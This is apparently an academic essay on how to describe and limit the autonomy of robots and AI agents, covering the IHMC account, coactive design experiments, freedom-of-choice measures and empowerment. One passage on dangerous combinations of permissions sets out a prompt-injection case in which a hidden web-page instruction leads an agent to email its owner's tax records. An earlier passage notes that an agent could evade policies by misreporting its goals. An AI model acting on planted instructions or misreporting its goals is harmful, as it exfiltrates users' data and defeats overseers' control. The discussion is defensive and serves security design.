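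Defenders of the IHMC account might object that the scripted rover can't chase the dust devil, so its performable set must be smaller. The account would then no longer rate the rovers equally, but only if "can" means "will, given its program". In that sense, any agent whose program fully determines its behaviour has only one performable action at a time. The curious rover might be such an agent, since fixed rules could determine which sight it finds most interesting. Almost every software agent would then have no room to choose between actions. For the account to work, "can" must refer to abilities and resources, and in that sense the scripted rover can reach the ridge.

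A stronger reply is that the people who adjust an agent's autonomy may be able to observe only its actions. In a coalition, they may not have access to the code of an ally's agent, let alone know whether the agent has motivations. A guard can still stop either rover from driving down a forbidden slope, because it checks the command regardless of the rover's purpose. If policies depended on goals, an agent could evade them by misreporting its goals. Equal ratings are therefore reasonable for setting limits, since both rovers could do the same damage with the same permissions.

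This reply justifies ignoring goals when enforcing limits, but not when deciding how wide the limits should be. Controllers who have read the script may let that rover drive near a cliff because they know it will turn back at the third rock, but they can't know this about the curious rover. Similarly, Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that a client who delegates openly has to trust the contractor to find a plan, choose among alternatives and persist, as well as to carry out each step.

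The IHMC researchers could also treat goals as abstract actions. KAoS already sorted actions into more and less general classes, and its vocabulary could include "choose a new target". The curious rover could perform this action but the scripted one could not, so their performable sets would differ after all. Controllers could permit the rover to choose targets within a hundred metres, or require it to announce each new target before setting off. This solution is supported by Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory, in which a client can delegate searching, planning and choosing as well as physical actions.

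The solution works only if the agent's program reveals its choices. Commands to the motors pass through the guard, but a goal can form and change inside the program without producing a command. The guard would depend on the program to report its goals accurately, which gives up some of the protection of an outside guard. An ally's agent might not report its goals at all.

Even with honest reports, the same problem can arise again with more abstract actions. Both rovers might be able to choose a target, but one takes targets from a fixed list while the other follows its curiosity. Their sets are equal again, although only the second has goals that arise from its own motivations. Adding "decide how to choose targets" to the vocabulary would separate these two rovers, but not another pair that differed in how they made that decision.

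We can also tell the rovers apart by describing what their programs would do in many situations. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, defines a robot's behaviour potential as the set of all courses of events that its algorithm can produce, from any starting state, within a time limit. The scripted rover would work in the same order in every course of events, while the curious one would vary the order according to what it saw. This comparison needs no theory of motivation, but it needs access to the algorithm or a great many trials. It also can't show whether varied behaviour comes from curiosity or from a random number generator.

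## The view that interdependence matters more than autonomy

A lander that has to swing its crane over at the right moment can plan around the scripted rover's movements, but it can't predict where the curious rover will be in an hour unless that rover sends it updates. From about 2010, several of the researchers behind the IHMC account came to think that this kind of dependence matters more to a team than how much freedom each member has.

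Matthew Johnson, an IHMC researcher who was also a doctoral student at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, led this work, called coactive design, with Bradshaw and others at both institutions. In *The fundamental principle of coactive design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) named interdependence as a critical factor in designing systems that combine people and agents. Interdependence here means the ways team members rely on one another's actions and information.

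### The case against levels of autonomy

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson and colleagues list six problems with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels as later researchers used them. One is that the levels rank different kinds of activity on a single scale. Gathering options is reasoning, selecting one is a decision and starting it is an action, while asking for approval and reporting back are teamwork. The order is also doubtful, because offering a few options can determine more of the outcome than choosing among them. A travel program that shows its user three flights out of two hundred has already made most of the decision.

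Whether a machine counts as fully autonomous also depends on how someone describes its task, and almost any machine does if the task is small enough. Some cars in the DARPA contest were fully autonomous at following an empty road but only semi-autonomous as drivers, because they couldn't deal with traffic.

The levels also present work as a sequence of turns, although team members mostly work at the same time. At level 6, the computer informs the person in time for a veto, so the person has to keep watching while the computer works and needs a way to stop it. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table lists no such function.

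Their most practical complaint is that a level doesn't help designers predict the effects of a change. Suppose a designer lets a computer select an option without waiting for a request. The computer moves up the scale, but the person no longer sees the alternatives or controls when the selection happens. A designer who looks only at the level learns about these losses after building and trying the system.

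These are good objections to a single scale, but the IHMC group had already made some of them. Bradshaw and colleagues argued in 2004 that autonomy has several dimensions. The 2011 article cites that work, yet oddly counts adjustable autonomy among the approaches that rely on levels. The objection about teamwork does apply to the IHMC sets, because a complete list of what a rover can, may and must do doesn't show which of those actions its partners depend on. The five-level scale for AI agents published in 2025 partly addresses this objection, since it defines each level by the user's role.

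### Help that is necessary and help that is only useful

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines dependence in terms of capacity, the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that an activity requires. An agent depends on help if it lacks some of the capacity to do the activity competently. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties use to manage their dependencies in a joint activity.

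A dependency is *hard* if the activity can't go ahead without the other party. A robot that can lift up to 50 pounds has a hard dependency on a helper when moving a heavier object. A dependency is *soft* if help would only make the work faster, safer or more reliable. People manage soft dependencies constantly, by telling a colleague that they are running late, warning someone to watch their step or mentioning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suggest, from their own observations, that handling soft dependencies well often separates great teams from good ones.

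The IHMC sets can represent hard dependencies, since an action that two agents can perform only together is jointly achievable, but they can't represent soft ones. If a rover can reach a ridge alone but would get there sooner with directions from an orbiter, the drive is classed only as achievable. The orbiter's permitted actions can include "send directions", but nothing in the sets connects that action with the rover's drive.

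Meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person lacks the capacity to see and so relies on a guide dog. To guide the person, the dog then needs to know where they want to go. Designers who give a robot a helper therefore have to check what the helper will need from the robot.

Johnson and colleagues ask designers to support these relationships through three properties. *Observability* means team members can see the relevant parts of each other's status and knowledge. *Predictability* means they can rely on each other's actions when planning their own. *Directability* means they can influence each other, whether by an order, a suggestion or a timely warning.

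To find out where a team needs these properties, the designer draws up a table that records, for every step of the task, who could perform it, how reliably, and who could support them. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that Terrence Fong built for a 2001 thesis. The robot could avoid obstacles but sometimes misjudged whether it could drive through one, and a person could judge this better. This entry in the table leads to three requirements. The robot must reliably ask before it proceeds, the person must be able to see the obstacle, and the answer must change what the robot does. Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

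### An experiment with a partner that made no mistakes

The group tested part of its argument with a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues paired each of 24 Delft students with a software partner. Each pair had to find coloured blocks in nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The players couldn't see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in.

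The partner carried out every order efficiently and remembered everything it had seen. It reported when it had finished a task and communicated nothing else. Every student played once under each of four conditions:

| Condition | What the student ordered | What the partner decided |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Each step, such as entering a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| Combined steps | Short sequences, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
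| Search | Finding or delivering a particular colour | Which room to search |
| Whole task | Achieving the goal | Which room to search, which colour to handle, and whether to find or deliver |

The researchers expected a more autonomous partner to be less work to manage but harder to follow, a problem they call opacity. At some point the opacity would cancel out the benefit, so the team with the most autonomous partner would not be the best one.

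The students' rankings confirmed that their burden and their awareness of what the partner was doing and would do next both fell as autonomy rose. The researchers used the Friedman test, which measures how consistently people rank a set of conditions. With four conditions, a chi-squared value above 7.8 is statistically significant, and 24 identical rankings would give 72. The value was 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for awareness, so the students agreed more closely about the loss of awareness than about the drop in burden.

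The evidence on speed is much weaker. Average completion time improved with autonomy up to a point and then got worse in the whole-task condition, as predicted, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical error, such as a redundant trip, added perhaps 30. Johnson and colleagues add that the whole-task condition was not the fastest for 83% of the students, but the expected figure would be 75% if the conditions made no difference. The gap is 20 students instead of 18, and chance alone would produce 20 or more about one time in four.

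Errors gave clearer signs of trouble:

- Both players held a block of the same colour at the same time almost only in the whole-task condition. No colour appeared twice in the required order, so one of them was wasting a trip.
- The students lost ten blocks in all, by dropping them in a hallway or delivering them out of order. Five of these losses came in the whole-task condition and three in the single-steps condition, where the students were busiest.
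- The partner blocked the student from entering a room far more often in the whole-task condition than in any other.

Ten lost blocks are too few to support a conclusion. The duplicated colours follow almost directly from the design, since only the whole-task partner chose its own colours. The blocked doorways are better evidence, because players in every condition had to share the rooms.

The partner also spent much less time idle as its autonomy increased, but the teams entered and delivered about the same number of rooms and blocks, respectively. Judging the system by how busy the partner was would therefore have favored the whole-task version. The students preferred the search version (chi-squared 22.2), and 15 of the 24 thought it made the best team, against 4 for the whole-task version. Their reasons included that it was predictable and "automatic, but still have control". One student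 called the search version the cleverest, although the whole-task partner could do more by itself.

### What the experiment did and did not vary

In the search condition, a student who ordered the partner to find a red block knew that it was looking for red. The whole-task partner needed no such order, so the student no longer had to give commands but also no longer knew what the partner was looking for. Johnson and colleagues left out any other exchange of information to show what happens when designers add autonomy and neglect interdependence. The results support their argument, but they don't show that autonomy itself made the partner hard to follow. Showing that would have required a condition in which a fully autonomous partner announced its plans.

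The experiment also did not test unreliable agents, because the partner never made a mistake. Even when the whole-task partner fetched a block that the student was already carrying, it had reasoned correctly from the information it had. If the partner had sometimes picked up the wrong colour, step-by-step control might have looked better, since the student could have caught the error.

The researchers also didn't vary permissions in the usual sense, since no rule put a room or a block off limits. The partner could make the same movements in all four conditions, but who decided on them changed. The results therefore bear more directly on the view of autonomy as control over decisions than on the IHMC account. An administrator could describe the difference as permission to choose a colour, but the experiment didn't test whether editing such permissions during play would help.

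Some evidence comes from a 2007 field study, cited by Johnson and colleagues, in which Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen observed scientists working remotely with a robot in Chile's Atacama Desert. As the robot became more autonomous, the scientists spent more time trying to understand why it had made certain decisions and less time on the microorganisms they were studying. The setting was realistic and the work mattered to the scientists, but a field study can't isolate the effect of autonomy as well as an experiment can.

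### Adding information back

Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, used the same game to study agents that explained their behaviour. The explanations improved people's experience of the game but didn't always improve the team's performance. Participants felt more aware of what the agents were doing but finished no faster. The researchers suspected that the game was so simple that people could guess what their partners would do, and that reading an explanation took about as much effort as it saved.

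This counts against a simple version of the coactive argument, in which less opacity means better teamwork. It also suggests that the game was poorly suited to detecting large effects on speed.

Other researchers later made the game more demanding by adding heavy blocks, which one player could carry out only while another held the door open. This created a hard dependency. In all-agent teams, sharing goals, such as which block an agent was about to deliver, helped more than sharing beliefs about which blocks were where. Sharing goals also made teams with a human member more efficient, but too much information made them less efficient because people couldn't keep up with it. The kind of information a partner shares therefore seems to matter more than the amount.

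People who can speak freely talk a good deal about soft dependencies. In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe a further experiment in which twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could say whatever they liked. About 60% of their communication consisted of progress updates and news about the surroundings, such as where a colour was, none of which was necessary to finish the game. When the order of the blocks was simple, the players mostly reported what they had seen and assigned tasks. As the order became more complex, they shifted mainly to progress updates. The experiment shows that people find such messages worth sending, but it had no silent teams for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much the messages help.

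### Grasping a hose by remote control

The most striking result for coactive design came from DARPA's 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose to a tap and drive a car. DARPA limited the flow of data between operator and robot to encourage autonomous solutions. The IHMC team accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay involved. It came first of 26 teams, with 52 of 60 possible points to the runner-up's 39.

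The team had first tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. This failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't detect whether it had a proper grip, and the operator had no chance to check during playback. The team then made the recording run one step at a time, with a preview of each movement, but the operator still had to start again after a bad grip. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

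During the five hose runs of the competition, the team used about ten such recordings per run, and half of the recordings needed no intervention. Eight of the fifty failed even with the operator's help, and the team recovered from all eight by trying something else. The operator used a virtual arm on the screen for 99% of arm commands and controlled individual joints for the other 1%. Johnson and colleagues report that the team would have failed three of the five runs without controlling individual joints.

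Winning a competition doesn't show how much a design method helped, because the teams also had different programmers and walking software, and DARPA's limits applied to a robot that no team could yet make fully reliable. The history of the hose recording is better evidence because the robot and the task stayed the same, and automation that had been too brittle became useful once a person could see what the robot was about to do and correct it.

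### Duties that belong to a whole team

Defenders of the IHMC account can reply that its policies already covered much of this. Robots on the Navy pier had to notify people, and the account had included joint actions since 2004. Bradshaw, Johnson and Feltovich also worked on extending KAoS to the duties of a team as a whole. *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, by van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues, distinguishes these collective obligations from individual ones, which each member must meet separately.

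Their example is a duty to keep a Mars crew safe. No single agent can perform "ensure safety", and nobody can know in advance who will be best placed to respond to an emergency. The researchers therefore wrote policies that turn the shared duty into individual duties when an event triggers it. A leader takes on the team's duty, may make a plan and may ask members to carry out parts of it. Members must tell the leader about any such event. If there is no leader, a member who can deal with the problem must become leader, and one who can't must alert everyone.

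In a simulated emergency, Brenda notices that her colleague Benny, an astronaut, has a spacesuit failure. In the most centralised team, she notifies the appointed leader, Herman. He asks a rover to bring Benny back, waits for it to report, asks Albert to operate, waits again, and then asks Anne to nurse Benny. In the least centralised team, Brenda alerts everyone and Anne volunteers to lead. Anne announces all three jobs at once, in order, and the rover, Albert and Herman each volunteer for one. The researchers could switch between eight kinds of team by choosing whether to appoint a leader and whether to turn on each of two policies.

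The same approach could fix the blocks game. An administrator could require the software partner to announce each colour before fetching it, and forbid it to pick up a colour the student had already claimed. The silent partner in the 2012 experiment had no such duties, so the experiment is not evidence against KAoS.

The reply has limits. The Mars prototype was a screen animation in which every action succeeded, and van Diggelen and colleagues left failed plans to future work. A guard can stop a forbidden movement, but in this prototype an agent fulfilled a duty to inform someone only because its own program looked up the duty and acted on it. Teamwork consists largely of such duties to act, so it relies more on the agents' cooperation than keeping robots out of a landing area does.

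Policies also don't help anyone discover which messages a team needs. Van Diggelen and colleagues knew that repeated alerts would be a nuisance, so they wrote a rule against passing on an alert that had come from a teammate. For less familiar work, someone first has to find out who relies on whom, and the tables of coactive design are for this purpose. Some soft help is also hard to write as a rule. "Report any rain" would produce useless messages for colleagues who are indoors, while "report anything relevant" leaves the agent to work out what is relevant.

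### What the researchers kept from the earlier account

Johnson and colleagues kept the two senses of autonomy and presented them as stages in the development of drones. Engineers first worked on self-sufficiency, or whether an aircraft could fly steadily and follow a route. They then turned to self-directedness, or what they were willing to let it do alone. Johnson and colleagues argued that more of either kind of autonomy won't solve the further problem of getting several aircraft to work well with their operators. They also said that a machine needs a little independence before it can be a partner.

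*Coactive Design* also keeps the two dimensions of the 2004 diagram. It connects capacity with the descriptive dimension, and permissions, prohibitions and lines of authority with the prescriptive one. But the researchers no longer treated adjusting autonomy as the central problem. Looking back on their own systems, including Kaa, they wrote that the main difficulty had been identifying what to adjust and when, which was made worse because it was hard to predict how a change would affect everyone else. In the newer method, the designer's table lists the options for adjustment as columns, one for each way of sharing the work.

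Later work in this tradition counts a joint activity as teamwork only if the work is interdependent and the participants intend to work together. The second condition brings back the question of an agent's own goals, which the IHMC sets leave out. In *Coactive Design*, a later slide presentation with the same title as the 2014 paper, Johnson applies the approach to AI in general and uses "robot", "AI" and "agent" almost interchangeably, on the grounds that they all have the same need for teaming. The need may be the same, but the useful kinds of help will differ. An operator steering a robot's hand needs to see the next movement before it happens. Someone who leaves a software agent to work overnight can't use live updates, and would get more from a list of its choices, with the doubtful ones at the top.

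## Whether sets of actions can describe an agent's freedom

People who adjust an agent's autonomy need a way to describe what the agent is free to do. The IHMC researchers used sets of actions but declined to measure them, so their account left open whether the rover that gained a night drive and two new duties had become less free. Economists faced the same problem when they wanted to compare how much choice different arrangements leave a person, apart from how satisfied the person is with the outcome.

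### How three axioms lead to counting

Economists use the term "opportunity set" for all the options from which a person can pick one. In 1990 Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a rule that would rank any two finite sets of this kind. They started from three axioms:

- **No choice:** Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom. Someone who can travel only by train has no choice, and neither has someone who can travel only by car.
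- **Monotonicity:** Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** If two sets both gain the same new option, their ranking stays the same.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three axioms, though each looks harmless on its own. Under this ranking, set A offers at least as much freedom as set B exactly when A has at least as many members (|A| ≥ |B|).

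The rover's four discretionary actions illustrate the proof. By the no-choice axiom, {photograph} and {scoop} tie. Add "ridge" to both, and by independence {photograph, ridge} ties with {scoop, ridge}. Likewise, {ridge} and {wind} tie, so adding "scoop" to both makes {scoop, ridge} tie with {scoop, wind}. Therefore {photograph, ridge} ties with {scoop, wind}, although the two sets share no action. Repeating these steps shows that all sets of equal size tie, and monotonicity and independence together rank larger sets above smaller ones.

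Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend this rule. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) reports that they saw their result as "a sort of impossibility theorem", because counting is so naive that at least one axiom must be wrong, and that they suspected independence. By the no-choice axiom, a traveller who has only a train is as free as one who has only a blue car. If both then gain a red car, independence implies that they are still equally free, even though the first can now choose between rail and road while the second can choose only the colour of the car.

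Amartya Sen objected to the no-choice axiom, under which all sets containing a single action offer the same freedom. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, quotes his example of a man going home from the office who may only hop on one leg in one case and may only walk in the other. Sen thought it absurd to call him equally free in both, because he would rather walk. A rover has no such preferences, but its operators do, and they would hardly give the same rating to a rover that may only survey a crater and one that may only drive in circles.

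Bringing in preferences also leads to a contradiction. Nearly a decade before Pattanaik and Xu, Jones and Sugden called an option significant if some reasonable person would choose it over everything else in the set. Suppose that adding a significant option increases freedom and adding any other option leaves it unchanged. Every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping, so {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop} but the same amount as {walk}. {walk} therefore offers more freedom than {hop}, but the no-choice axiom ranks them equally.

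Van Hees tried to repair independence by making the value of a new option depend on how much it differs from the options already there. He measured this as the distance to the nearest existing option. His method fails for something as ordinary as holidays of one, two, three or four weeks:

1. {1} and {4} tie, since neither offers a choice.
2. Three weeks is further from one than from four, so {1, 3} beats {3, 4}.
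3. Two weeks is one week from the nearest member of each set, so adding it preserves the order, and {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}.
4. Starting again from step 1 but adding two weeks before three gives the opposite result.

Measuring the distance to the farthest option leads to a similar contradiction. These results support Jung and colleagues' decision not to rank agents on a single scale, though they don't rule out every measure of freedom.

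The IHMC account also has an advantage over the economists' version because it separates inability from prohibition. *Ranking Sets of Objects* describes someone who can't become a footballer, either because of a physical disability or because the state bans black players. Many people would see the ban as a greater loss of freedom, but the opportunity set is the same in both cases. In the IHMC account, the disability limits what the person can perform, while the ban limits what the person may do.

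### One action under ten names

The count also depends on how finely someone describes the actions. Suppose an administrator replaces "photograph a rock" in the rover's vocabulary with ten entries, one for each exposure setting. The rover now has thirteen discretionary actions instead of four, although its camera and policies have not changed.

A proportion also depends on how the actions are listed. The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed dividing the number of listed actions someone is free to take by the total number listed. If the rover is free to take its achievable actions, its score is 5/12, or 0.42. Splitting the photograph into ten actions raises the score to 14/21, or 0.67. Splitting only the forbidden drive down the steep slope into ten lowers it from 0.42 to 5/21, or 0.24.

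The KAoS vocabulary lists only the actions that policies need to mention. If an administrator worried about photography wrote separate rules for ten kinds of photograph, the vocabulary would list more actions, and the rover would look freer by any count of them.

Comparing sets by inclusion avoids the problem. If controllers lift a ban and change nothing else, the new permitted set contains the old one, no matter how finely anyone divides the actions. But inclusion can't settle the case of the night drive.

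### Measuring what actions can bring about

Another approach is to look at the results of actions. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) describe empowerment, a quantity they first proposed in 2005 to study how organisms sense and act. They treat the world as a communication channel. The agent puts information in by acting and reads it back later through its sensors. Empowerment is the most information that the channel could carry.

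*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) uses the example of a corkscrew to motivate its measure. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared. Empowerment is meant to measure this preparedness without specifying a goal.

For a single action in state s, the formula is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is the agent's action and S′ is what it senses next. I is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions. These probabilities are used only to measure the channel, and the agent need not follow them when it acts. To look further ahead, A can stand for a sequence of actions and S′ for what the agent senses at the end.

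If each action fully determines its result, the information equals the uncertainty about the result, which is greatest when all the reachable results are equally likely. So with N distinguishable results, empowerment is log₂ N.

Suppose a rover can take eight routes. Five lead to a ridge, and the other three lead to a crater, a dune and the lander. Eight routes to eight different places would give log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but these lead to only four places, so they give at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Choosing among the routes with equal probability gives only about 1.55 bits, because the rover goes to the ridge five times in eight. It reaches the maximum if it goes to each place a quarter of the time, which means taking each ridge route one time in twenty.

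The same calculation works for permissions, if only the permitted actions enter the formula:

| Change | Permitted routes | Reachable places | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Controllers ban one ridge route | 7 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Controllers ban the route to the crater | 7 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| An administrator lists each ridge route as two | 13 | 4 | 2 bits |

Counting actions gives the same result for both bans, but only the ban on the crater removes a destination for the rover. Empowerment can be calculated first for all the actions the rover can perform, then for only those it is also permitted to perform. The difference, here about 0.4 bits, roughly measures how much the rules restrict the rover.

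However, somebody still has to decide which results count as different. The five ridge routes leave different tracks in the sand and use different amounts of power. If the description of the state includes tracks, the rover reaches eight states and has 3 bits after all. This is the same naming problem, applied to results instead of actions, but it is still progress because controllers probably find it easier to say which results they care about than to agree on how to divide up an action.

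Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that influence contributes to empowerment only so far as the agent can observe it. If a rover can knock over an antenna but can't detect that it has done so, that ability adds nothing to its empowerment. This makes sense for an organism deciding where to go, but people who set limits on an agent should use the results they themselves can observe.

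According to the same paper, the quantity is notoriously hard to compute. Even with eight actions, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 five-step sequences, and researchers have to approximate the quantity for most real tasks.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether a result is good or bad. Permission to photograph a new rock and permission to ram the lander can each add one result, and therefore the same number of bits. Empowerment can correct the counting of actions, but the sets are still needed for diagnosis, because a total in bits doesn't show whether an engineer or a controller should act when a result is out of reach.

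Researchers have recently applied the measure to people as well. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines it for a person who works beside a robot and can observe each result before acting again, with the robot's behaviour treated as part of the person's environment. In principle, this could show how much influence people lose when a robot gains a permission, a loss that the robot's own sets of actions don't record.

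### Permissions that are safe only one at a time

The IHMC sets correctly represent Jung and colleagues' example of two reasonable policies that together silence a group. The permitted set then contains no communication, and software could detect this by searching for a class of actions that has become empty.

Dangerous combinations of permissions are harder to detect. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a danger sometimes called the "lethal trifecta", in which an AI agent has access to its owner's private data, reads content from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to email the owner's tax records to a certain address. The agent reads the page, mistakes the text for a request, opens the records and sends them. If the owner had permitted the agent to read web pages, open files and send email, no step broke a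 rule. The theft would have failed if the agent had lacked any one of these three permissions.

Li and colleagues report on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026 and combined access to the user's computer with messaging and a marketplace for add-ons. An initial audit found that 341 of 2,857 add-ons (about 12%) were malicious, and later reports put the number of malicious add-ons at 1,184. Hostile content is therefore common enough that owners need to take the risk of such combinations seriously.

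A set of permitted actions can't express a rule that allows any two of three actions but not all three. If the set includes reading private files, opening web pages and sending email, theft of private data is possible. If one of these is missing, the agent loses harmless uses of it, such as emailing a summary of a web page when it has opened no private file.

KAoS policies can express more than the diagram suggests, because Jung and colleagues include "previous history" among the properties that can describe an action. An administrator could forbid the agent to send email once it has both opened private files and read a stranger's page. The permitted set would then shrink as the agent worked. Each diagram shows the sets at one moment, and the policies determine how they change.

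But an administrator would first have to think of the dangerous combination, and a vocabulary of 100 actions contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. In 2004 Jung and colleagues were investigating a query that would follow an action's consequences to a chosen depth. Such a query might find some dangerous combinations in advance. Two agents could also divide the steps, with one reading the records and the other sending them, and a guard that tracks only its own agent's history would miss the combination.

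### Actions that are forbidden but valid

Some actions have an effect only because people's rules give them one. An actor can say the words of a wedding ceremony on stage, and is allowed to, but nobody gets married. A registrar who says the same words at a real wedding marries the couple. The actor lacks what lawyers call a power, the capacity under a system of rules to change someone's rights, duties or status.

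In 1996 the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot published a formal analysis of such powers. It uses a conditional, A ⇒ₛ B, which means that in institution s, doing A counts as bringing about B. An agent has the power to bring about B if some act of that agent counts as doing so. The subscript is necessary because the same ceremony may create a marriage under a church's rules but not under state law.

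Power is separate from permission. Suppose a bishop forbids a priest to marry a particular couple, and the priest marries them anyway. Under the church's rules, the marriage may be valid even though the priest faces punishment.

Software agents can get into the same position. Suppose a company lets an agent use its account with an office supplier but forbids it to spend more than £500. Under the supplier's terms, every order from that account counts as the company's.

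| Order | Can the agent send it? | May it? | Would it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 of paper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A £2,000 printer | Yes | No | Yes |
| £200 of paper from a shop that accepts orders only from staff | Yes | Yes | No |
| £200 of paper while the network is down | No | Yes | Yes, if it arrived |

In the IHMC account, ordering the printer and driving down the steep slope are both performable but forbidden. They differ in practice because a printer order that gets past the guard leaves the company owing £2,000, and tightening the agent's policies won't cancel the debt. To remove the agent's power to commit it to such orders, the company has to close its supplier account or persuade the supplier to change its terms.

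Defenders of this view could add "place a binding order" to the vocabulary and treat the agent's account with the supplier as one of its resources. Power would then be part of capability. This works for a single situation, but it puts a legal rule on the axis meant to describe ability. The agent would become less capable whenever the supplier rewrote its terms, and engineers could not fix that. A separate set for valid actions seems clearer wherever agents sign, buy, appoint or approve.

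The IHMC group's robots on the Navy pier obeyed something like a power, since a team leader's request to an outside robot counted as an order only after the commander had assigned the robot to the team. KAoS represented this as a rule about which requests the robot was permitted to act on. Such a rule is enough when a guard controls every effect of a request, because a forbidden order then has no effect. When a supplier, bank or court decides what an action amounts to, a forbidden action can still be valid, or a permitted one invalid.

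### How present schemes rate AI agents

Recent schemes for AI agents mostly use levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most autonomy evaluations rely on capability benchmarks. The paper describes a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can do every task without oversight or control. A highly capable agent under strict supervision has no obvious place on that scale, because its skills fit one level and its supervision fits another.

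*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, separates an agent's level of autonomy from its capability. It illustrates all five levels with the same model, tools, computer and request to study the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The levels differ in who makes the decisions. When the user is a collaborator, the user and agent divide the work, and the user can edit the plan or take over. As a consultant, the user comments on the plan but can't take control. As an approver, the user is needed only for obstacles such as a login screen, and as an observer, the user has only an emergency off-switch.

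Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision has high autonomy but little agency. An agent with many tools has more agency than that program, but less autonomy if it keeps asking its user for feedback.

An agent that can't browse the web has less agency in this sense, whether nobody has built the connection or its owner has withheld access. The IHMC distinction between ability and permission separates these two cases. An owner who wants to know why the agent failed to check a fact would still have to find out which one was the cause.

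Feng and colleagues' proposals for using the levels reintroduce capability. They suggest that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, which is a limit on permission. They also sketch a test for assigning an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at the top level. Otherwise, a user becomes more involved in each round until the agent succeeds. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs to succeed. An agent that acts without consulting anyone and gets half its tasks wrong could receive a low level, although nobody has restricted it. Feng and colleagues present the test as an early idea, and a certificate would also require evidence that the agent stays within its level. Even so, the certifying body shouldn't treat a poor result as a sign of restraint.

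*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to assess risk. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) instead uses Mirsky's scale, on which an agent reaches level 3 only if it can recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. The agents in that study appeared to operate at level 2, yet they could send email, manage files and run commands on a computer. An agent can rank low on this scale because it lacks that skill and still be able to do a lot of damage.

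In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the code that runs an agent for its potential impact and for human oversight. Inspecting code avoids the risk of running an unfamiliar agent, but Feng and colleagues point out that it doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, combine Feng and colleagues' levels with five levels of agency. At the lowest level, an agent works only with the text it receives. The next levels add safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, changes that are easy to undo and, at the highest level, changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. Ranking actions by how hard they are to reverse partly supplies the weights that the IHMC sets lack. Safin and Balta also say that an extra tool adds agency only if it expands what the agent can accomplish in its task,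 which puts the reasoning behind empowerment into words. But agency in their scheme depends on both the tools an agent has and the data the law lets it use, so the scheme again merges ability with permission.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) explicitly separate what an agent can do, rated from C1 to C5, from what it may do, rated from A1 to A5. They criticise Feng and colleagues for offering no way to assess an agent's capabilities or the consequences of giving it a certain level. In their own scheme, capability limits permission, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. The IHMC researchers had also wanted to limit permissions to what an agent could probably achieve.

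ExxonMobil deployed two systems at one level below what each is capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4 but operates at A3, where people supervise and approve consequential actions, because a badly run repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but operates at A2, where it can only advise, because a wrongly sized piece of equipment is very hard to replace once it is down a well.

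These cases show that a company can use the distinction in practice. Zheng and colleagues don't report error rates at different levels, so the cases don't show how much harm the lower levels prevented. The data system also illustrates a limit of levels, because the main worry is the repair job, and a policy could require approval for that one type of action while the rest of the system runs on its own.

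| Scheme | What its levels describe | Does it separate ability from permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Range of tasks and lack of oversight | No |
| Mirsky | What the agent can do alone, including knowing when to hand over | No |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role | Partly: it separates the user's role from capability, but "agency" covers both missing and withheld tools |
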